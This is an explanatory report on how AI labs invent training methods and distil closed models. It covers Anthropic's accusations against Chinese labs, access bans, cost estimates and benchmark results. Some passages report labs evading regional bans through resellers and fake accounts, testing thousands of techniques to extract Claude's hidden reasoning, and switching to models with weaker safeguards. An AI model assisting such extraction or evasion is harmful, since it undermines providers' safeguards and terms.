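Inventing a method can take much less compute than proving that it works at the frontier. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, AdamW, ways of removing duplicate text, formats that store numbers less precisely, and techniques for spreading training across many chips. For each one, Barnett added up the calculations needed to train every model in the original paper and estimated the total speed of the hardware.

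The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations on one machine with eight chips. Those behind MLA took about 1.6 × 10²³, almost 4,000 times as many. Nine innovations took a negligible number of calculations. Most of these were more efficient ways of computing the same result, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed thousands of chips for a short time. For the other innovations, the number of calculations grew about 2.5-fold a year.

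Barnett asked whether limits on compute would slow this kind of research. He found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically, though he expected the typical innovation to need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued.

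Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published when they introduced a method. The count omits failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, and spending figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI suggest that this omitted work can cost a great deal. So a small team may be able to invent a method that only a rich lab can afford to validate.

Barnett didn't record whether the inventors had used other people's weights, but most of them must have worked without anything like today's open-weight models. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, and 22 of them date from before 2023, when Meta released the first Llama model. The seven innovations from universities include AdamW and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention. At least one entry, LLM.int8(), did require finished weights, because it is a method for running an already trained model with less precise numbers.

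The list probably understates the value of open weights, because it leaves out post-training. It also can't include methods that closed labs have kept secret, so it doesn't measure how much of the frontier labs' progress comes from secret research.

### How MLA, GRPO and Muon reached other labs

A transformer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token as it writes. MLA stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. DeepSeek introduced MLA in its V2 model in May 2024. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that in DeepSeek's own tests grouped-query attention performed worse than ordinary attention, while MLA did much better than grouped-query attention. He lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 among the models that later adopted MLA.

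As with R1, DeepSeek published a paper and the weights together, but the paper explained the design. The weights mattered more to people who wanted to run or modify the model.

Code can be more important than the paper or the weights for small details. DeepSeek's V4 uses two newer forms of attention, and in their report on the model, DeepSeek's researchers leave out some details and refer readers to their open-source code. A developer could publish such code without the weights, but developers often publish it because people need it to run a model whose weights are open.

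GRPO also came from DeepSeek, which first tried it in 2024 on its own 7-billion-parameter maths model. Other labs learned the method from DeepSeek's papers, and many tested it on Qwen. DeepSeek still uses GRPO. For V4, it used the method to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model.

The Muon optimiser spread without any important release of weights. Keller Jordan and six co-authors published it in 2024 as an online article with code. *Muon optimizer*, the page that hosts the code, reports a gain of over 30% in data efficiency for less than 3% more training time. According to varunneal, a blogger who has analysed the winning entries, the method grew out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Contestants train from scratch, so they need a shared target and shared code but no one else's weights.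 The contest also makes it harder to make a method look good by comparing it with a weak baseline. Jordan has said that, for new optimisers, he trusts only such contests, known as speedruns.

Muon sped up training by 35% in that contest and by about 25% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, according to PyTorch, which develops a widely used AI software library. Moonshot then worked out how to use Muon at larger scale and published its method, code and weights. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4, citing both Jordan's article and Moonshot's paper. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further refinement, which applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism, and cites supporting results from GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Each of these labs pretrained its own models, so the method spread almost entirely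 through papers and code.

Open releases may have contributed more to V4's use of attention sinks, which let an attention head ignore most of the text when none of it is relevant. DeepSeek credits a 2024 paper and a 2025 publication by OpenAI, which released open-weight models with this feature that year. OpenAI might have kept the feature private if it had released no open models, although the underlying idea was already public.

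### What a closed model contributes

Developers can use closed models as performance targets. DeepSeek compared V4 with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that V4 scored slightly lower on reasoning tests, and estimated that it was three to six months behind. A lab can use such a comparison to estimate how far behind it is, but not to determine whether its architecture, data or post-training is causing the gap.

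A closed model can also grade another model's answers when there is no simple automatic check, which is most useful once the model being graded can follow instructions. Early architecture tests usually need no grader, because researchers measure how well two small models predict text that neither saw in training. Grades from a stronger model could help researchers choose between finished versions, but they could attribute a difference in grades to the change being tested only if the versions were otherwise alike.

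Outsiders can sometimes infer a little about a closed model's design from how it behaves. For example, Epoch AI thinks it plausible that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, because they run much faster. But the speed might also come from a more efficient form of attention or better hardware. A rival would have to build and test alternative designs to find out which would make its own model faster.

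## Gathering training data from closed models

A lab that has chosen an architecture and a training method still needs training data. Post-training needs hard tasks paired with good answers, ideally with the reasoning in between. The internet has much less of this than of ordinary text for pretraining, but a closed model can produce it on request.

### From a prompt to a finished training item

Labs use closed models in five main ways when building a dataset: to write new tasks, answer them, write out the reasoning behind an answer, rewrite or filter existing text, and grade answers. A lab can use a closed model for one of these and do the rest some other way.

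In an invented example, a lab wants its model to reason better about business data. It gives a closed model some topics and sample questions and asks for thousands more. One of the new questions is how the number of sales changed at a shop whose average sale rose from $40 to $44 while its revenue fell by 1%. The lab sends this question back to the closed model four times, asking for the reasoning as well as the answer. In three attempts, the closed model divides 0.99 by 1.10, gets 0.90, and concludes that the shop made 10% fewer sales. In the fourth, it adds the two percentages and gets 11%.

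A short program checks the sum and finds the fourth attempt wrong, so the lab drops it. If the question had no single right answer, the closed model could grade the attempts against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Here the model only has to pick the clearest of the three correct attempts, cut the repetition and put the text into the lab's usual format. The lab then checks that the question doesn't duplicate another one or appear in a public test. The finished item contains the question, a few lines of reasoning and the answer.

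For supervised fine-tuning, the lab would use the whole item. For reinforcement learning, it would keep only the question and the answer, "10%", and check the student's own attempts against it. It could also pair a correct attempt with a wrong one to teach the student which to prefer. Items for training agents take more work, because they need a software environment in which the student can act and a test of whether it succeeded.

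If all four attempts had made the same mistake on a question no program could check, the lab might have accepted the wrong answer because the attempts agreed.

### What Anthropic has reported

The most detailed account of how companies gather training data from closed models is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each consisting of a request and Claude's response.

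DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges, but they covered several of the five jobs. According to Anthropic, it had Claude grade answers against rubrics to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning may differ from how the answer was actually produced, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound. DeepSeek also requested inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

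Moonshot concentrated on tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool coordination. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter that Reuters saw. The Reuters story, carried by Euronext, reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven labs and gave new counts for five of them.

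| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
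| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if the September figure includes every exchange in the June letter, it also includes at least 122 million others, or about 2 million a day if spread over 6 June to the end of July. Either the traffic grew sharply after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

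Nor can the counts be read as numbers of training examples. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says that most of them served to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. The September report describes all five jobs:

| Job | What the labs had Claude do, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Zhipu had it write tasks and set up tests for them |
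| Answering | Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved answers |
| Writing out reasoning | Alibaba had it reason in writing before each answer, then turned the transcripts into examples for supervised fine-tuning |
| Rewriting and filtering | Xiaomi had it turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges; Zhipu had it score and filter training data |
| Grading | Zhipu had it grade the answers of another American lab's model to security problems |

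Some of these labs could use their own users' requests as tasks instead of having Claude invent them. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of giving Claude their users' conversations with the labs' own models, including names, company data and other sensitive material. Developers of popular models, unlike university groups, have a steady supply of such requests, which reflect what people want from a model better than invented tasks do.

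A lab can also obtain Claude's answers without querying Claude itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that sit between users and Claude. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up such a service through a shell company, and infers that the purpose was to collect exchanges for training.

### The replies, and how far to trust the figures

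Anthropic says it identified the labs in its February report from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies confirmed some of Anthropic's findings, but outsiders can't check the counts because the records belong to Anthropic. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

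The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made similar accusations in September. They named five firms from Anthropic's September report, plus StepFun, and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The targets they listed included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their advisory adds some weight to Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies. OpenAI and Google had reported distillation of their own models in February, and Google's report included a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

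Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and The Edge Singapore reported that the company had no comment. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported on a dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied online that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days. His reply, which was not a company statement, appeared in Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (2026).

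Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a small amount of late post-training on those answers or earlier use of other Claude models. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot sent its requests mostly to Opus, a different line of Claude models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected that the government had offered no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

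The Chinese government denied the accusation about K3 and defended distillation in general. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the practice widespread in both China and the United States. After the agencies' advisory in September, the ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and says that frontier labs routinely use it on their own models, but it objects to the lack of permission, the false accounts and the scale. The charge of a double standard still has some force, because Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it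 of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

### Projects that published what they did

Much of this practice is public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an article carried by AsiaOne. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies now sell software that automates the process, and specialist workers prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a difficult question and can then reuse it for training.

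In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

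Alibaba researchers described a more systematic version in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained small Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to do the planning. None of the three organisations responded to Reuters. The review shows how widely Chinese developers use American models' answers, but not what share of any company's training data those answers make up.

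Western researchers do the same. In March 2023 a Stanford team published Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote. The team gave the OpenAI model 175 tasks written by people, had it produce new tasks and answers in the same style, and paid OpenAI less than $500.

In 2025, the s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington, used closed models to produce and select training data. The team gathered about 59,000 existing questions and collected reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. It removed badly formatted items and questions that two Qwen models could already solve, using Anthropic's Claude to check the Qwen models' answers. Claude also sorted the remaining questions by subject so that the team could choose a varied set. The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the final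 1,000 items. Ai2 also used GPT-4o to write prompts and judge answers for its Tülu 3 models, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1.

All these academic teams collected data from a closed model and used it to train an open one. If open weights were restricted, they would still have the data, but in time the only models they could train on it would be outdated. Companies with their own base models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, could continue as before.

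### Paying people instead

Before strong closed models existed, developers hired people for all five jobs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. Labs now buy much of this work from data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit programmers, doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write difficult tasks, model answers and rubrics.

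A rough calculation shows why a follower lab would rather get training data from a closed model than from human experts. Suppose an expert earns $80 an hour and needs half an hour to write and check one item. Ten thousand items then cost $400,000, before the data company's fee. If a closed model charges $10 per million tokens and makes four attempts of 5,000 tokens at each task, each item costs 20 cents. With another five cents for grading and cleaning, 10,000 items cost $2,500. These prices are invented, and a long programming task could cost many times more, but the difference is so large that the closed model would still be cheaper even if the assumptions were far off. The closed model can also produce the items within hours.

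It is still worth paying people to produce training data for tasks the closed model gets wrong. A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy, so on the hardest tasks it has to rely on experts, automatic checks or its own model's best attempts. A follower lab that trains on the frontier model's answers benefits somewhat from those experts' work without hiring them. It can then spend its own money on the few subjects where the leading models are weak.

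Paying people for answers doesn't guarantee that people wrote them, either. In 2023 researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Hiring a data company also reveals something about a lab's plans. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, because Meta could learn from Google's orders what Google was working on.

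### Terms, bans and hidden reasoning

Developers of closed models can limit this use in several ways, starting with their contract terms. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission, according to AsiaOne. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

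The terms affect researchers who work openly. Stanford's team allowed only non-commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms ruled out competing products. But judging by the papers that Reuters found, such terms seem to have stopped few people from publishing this kind of work.

Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have evaded even its regional ban, which should have a stronger effect because it refuses access altogether. The company doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but the labs used resellers and false accounts to reach it in every campaign Anthropic has described. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*,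 doubts that the United States can stop this distillation.

These bans still hinder the labs, because someone has to keep replacing accounts and resellers may lose access mid-project. Anthropic can now also require identity checks when an account appears to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country. Nobody has published an estimate of how much data the labs would have collected without such obstacles, so their total effect is unknown.

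Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is valuable training data because it shows the steps as well as the result. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Labs have tried to recover the full text, and Anthropic describes one that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added more protection with Fable 5.1.

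When a developer shows only a summary of its model's reasoning, other labs lose the most convenient form of training data, but they can still collect the model's final answers and any explanations it gives on request. They can train on the answers alone, ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning, as DeepSeek did, or use the answers to check their own model's reasoning.

Restrictions on particular subjects seem to have worked at least once. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers too poor. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. A developer can protect its own model, but the data remains available as long as it is easier to collect from a rival model of similar strength.

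A provider cannot take back answers that a lab has already saved. Shanghai Jiao Tong's 10,750 examples would train a new model just as well even if OpenAI closed every account the researchers had used. Tighter access would mainly affect the next round of data, which a lab needs whenever closed models improve. A lab that lost access could instead get data from human experts, its own model, or an open-weight model running on its own machines.

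## How much a stronger model's outputs improve a new model

If a follower lab lost access to closed models, the size of the setback would depend on how much a model improves when it trains on a stronger model's outputs. People disagree about this more than about any other aspect of distillation, partly because few of the measurements use a closed model as the teacher.

### Where a teacher's outputs enter training

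Labs use a teacher's outputs mainly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training follows the main pretraining run and concentrates on material such as maths, code and worked solutions. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that separating the two stages isn't useful here, because in both the student learns to predict the next token of the teacher's text. He says that a typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

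In reinforcement learning, the student has to make its own attempts. Training raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts, relative to their probability when the student wrote them. Another model's solution may be one the student would almost never write, so it is little evidence of which of the student's own habits lead to right answers. Even the student's own attempts go out of date as its weights change. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports discarding any attempt by a version of the model more than 40 training steps old.

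A closed model can still grade the student's attempts, but this can be expensive. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, with reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At a hypothetical price of five cents per attempt, grading them with a closed model would have cost $266,000, more than the $202,000 that DeepSeek estimates for the run's computing. DeepSeek used automatic checks instead. Though the price is only illustrative, the calculation supports Lambert's view that Chinese labs can't afford to use the strongest closed models this way. He also thinks it wouldn't help them much, because such grades are noisy.

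The teacher's examples matter more before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a student solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts then has a 15% chance of containing a success, and the student learns nothing from a group without one. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the student's success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%. A lab without a teacher can instead sample many more attempts from the student and fine-tune on the few successes, but this takes more compute.

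Distillation from a teacher might also give a student new ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning can't. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but the original base models did as well or better when given many tries. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a student more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. If so, a lab with a weak base model needs a teacher much more than a lab with a strong one does.

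### Training on text or on probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Distillation originally meant training a student model to match all of the teacher's probabilities, a narrower meaning than training on the teacher's answers.

For example, suppose a teacher is halfway through an algebra problem and gives "factor" a 60% chance of being the next word, "expand" 30% and "substitute" 10%. A student trained on the probabilities gets all three numbers at once, while a student trained on the text gets only the word the teacher picked. The second student would need about 230 samples from this same point to estimate the 30% with a typical error of three percentage points, and a long solution contains thousands of such points.

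If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities means minimising −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over the whole vocabulary. Training it on the teacher's text means minimising −log q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's writing, the second measure equals the first, so text carries the same information but with much more noise.

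Outsiders normally get only the text a closed model generates. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert explains that a lab can't train a new model to match a closed model's probabilities through an API, because the API doesn't provide the necessary information. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name than "distillation" for what labs do with closed models. To match a teacher model's full probabilities, a lab needs the teacher's weights, so the teacher has to be an open model or one of the lab's own.

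This limit may be becoming more important. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher gives its probabilities for each token. The student learns from its own writing, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a version in which the model is its own teacher matches reinforcement learning on reasoning with 10 to 100 times less compute. Lambert expects post-training to depend more on versions with several teachers. Follower labs can train those teachers themselves, but most universities would need open ones.

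### What smaller models gained from DeepSeek-R1

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned other developers' open models on them. The models included four sizes of Qwen2.5. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned models, although it expected this to improve them substantially. In the table, MATH is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

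| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
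| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The largest Qwen student reached 91% of R1's AIME score, and the smallest reached only 36%. On the easier MATH problems, even the smallest reached 86% of R1's score. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing on the four-choice questions would get about 25%. Distillation therefore gave the smallest student a lot of skill at routine competition maths and little at science.

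Size doesn't explain all of these differences, because a student with a better base model gains more from a teacher's examples. DeepSeek started the two smallest students from versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, which probably raised their maths scores relative to the others. It also distilled R1 into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the Qwen model half its size.

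DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The distilled model scored 26 points higher on AIME, 17 higher on LiveCodeBench and 7 higher on GPQA. Part of the AIME gap reflects DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe, since *DAPO* later reached 50% from the same base with a better one, but the distilled model still scored 23 points higher than that.

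Very few examples may be enough to get much of this benefit. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes an experiment that also began with Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers had R1 solve all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned the model on the solutions. It could outperform models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, which used far more data and compute. The researchers attribute this to the more flexible reasoning that the model picked up from R1. But old AIME problems are ideal preparation for a new AIME exam, so 920 examples would probably do less for a broader set of skills.

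These comparisons also leave out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek estimated computing costs of $202,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1's remaining training, excluding pretraining. A lab that can use an existing teacher avoids most of this cost, but someone has to pay to develop the teacher first. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

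R1 is an open-weight model, so these results don't directly measure what a follower lab gains from a closed one. Anyone running R1 can read its full reasoning and generate as many examples as their hardware allows. Companies usually hide at least part of a closed model's reasoning, and Lambert thinks training on its answers without that reasoning would be very hard. A closed model as strong as R1 would therefore probably help less than R1 did. Still, some direct evidence shows that closed models can help a lot. A base model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of solutions from o1's API beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public version of o1, on AIME. Today's closed models are also far stronger than R1, which may partly make up for the hidden reasoning.

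### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI used DeepSeek's results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. Epoch AI finds the large difference between these estimates suspicious, and looked for evidence from broader sets of tests.

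Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's training also included methods other than distillation, so distillation could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than their teachers. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do clearly worse on some tests, often those that require a lot of factual recall.

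These examples measure different savings, one in training data and the other in parameters. Epoch AI concludes only that the evidence weakly suggests a several-fold saving in compute. It guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap between labs by a factor of several but doesn't close it. With a threefold saving, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as though it had three tenths.

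Distillation saves a smaller share of a lab's total research compute than of the compute for its final training runs, because those runs use only a minority of the total. If a lab spends 20% of its research compute on final runs, roughly MiniMax's share, and distillation cuts the compute for those runs by two thirds, the lab saves about 13% of the total. It may save more if a teacher's data also lets it skip some experiments, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover.

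A lab doesn't need much data to train a new model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, which would be about 5,000 tokens for each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many.

Lambert thinks distillation is especially attractive to Chinese labs because it lets them buy compute indirectly. A lab with money but too few chips can pay for a closed model's answers, which the provider's chips produce. Getting around a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips. Labs elsewhere also use other organizations' chips. Ai2, for example, used millions of hours of donated chip time to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3 because it lacked the chips and money to do so itself. An API also charges only for what a lab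 uses, whereas a large cluster is a long commitment.

### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic's February counts for Moonshot and MiniMax add up to about 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compares this with the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, and says the extra data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at about 100 billion tokens for MiniMax.

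The result depends heavily on the assumed length. Under the same assumption, the more than 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, while Microsoft used 3.55 trillion tokens of all kinds to mid-train its model. Alibaba is unlikely to have trained on that much text from Claude, so most of the exchanges were probably shorter than assumed or served other purposes.

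Lambert calls quantity a crude measure of impact. He says that in most distillation, labs use a model to process and refine data they already have, so they may use many tokens to get a few good ones. Adding a teacher model's answers to an existing training recipe also takes research, and some teachers unexpectedly make the student model worse.

Microsoft AI repeatedly fine-tuned new versions of its model on reasoning that earlier versions had written. It found that about a million examples were enough to match the earlier version's performance. Adding many more helped little and risked making the model's answers too uniform for later reinforcement learning. For a fixed number of tokens, a wider range of problems helped more than extra solutions to the same ones.

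Token counts can also be misleading about what a dataset is for. In Microsoft's final fine-tuning set, examples about general helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the items but 2% of the tokens, because maths and coding solutions are much longer. A lab could change how a model treats its users with a dataset that adds very few tokens to the total.

The effect also depends on what the student model can already do. Training on 920 examples greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B, which had received no training as a reasoning model. DeepSeek already had its own reasoning models and could produce millions of examples. This is consistent with Lambert's view that the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report had a negligible impact on DeepSeek's next model, V4. Lambert's judgement predates Anthropic's July report of over 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek.

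### Models that learned to reason without a teacher

R1-Zero is the simplest test of whether a lab needs a stronger model's reasoning to train its own. DeepSeek trained its own base model on problems with checkable answers, using only reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored only two points higher. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer and it began to check and revise its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

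R1-Zero mixed languages, and its reasoning was hard to read. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, compared with R1's 83.3%. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 1,444, compared with R1's 2,029. To fix these problems, DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on thousands of readable worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning again. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, and people and DeepSeek's own V3 model rewrote them, so this step didn't need an outside teacher either.

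Fine-tuning on the examples improved the model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but the set was so small that the model's AIME score fell to 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. Further reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from its own attempts, brought the score back to 74.0%.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero may have learned from other models indirectly. It says it deliberately used no synthetic data in pretraining, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. To test whether this exposure mattered, the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its training data is very unlikely to have included a reasoning model's output. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.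 So the method works without text from earlier reasoning models, although this much smaller model scored far below R1-Zero.

A lab also needs a strong enough base model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters and more. A university group working with small models would therefore find it harder than DeepSeek did to train a model without a teacher.

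In June 2026 Microsoft described a much larger attempt, MAI-Thinking-1, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI says it trained the model from scratch without distilling from other companies' models. It kept text written by language models out of the pretraining data as far as it could, and excluded sites such as Hugging Face, where people share machine learning datasets. The model had seen no prepared examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters preferred its answers to Sonnet's by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus's answers to its answers by 52% to 43%.

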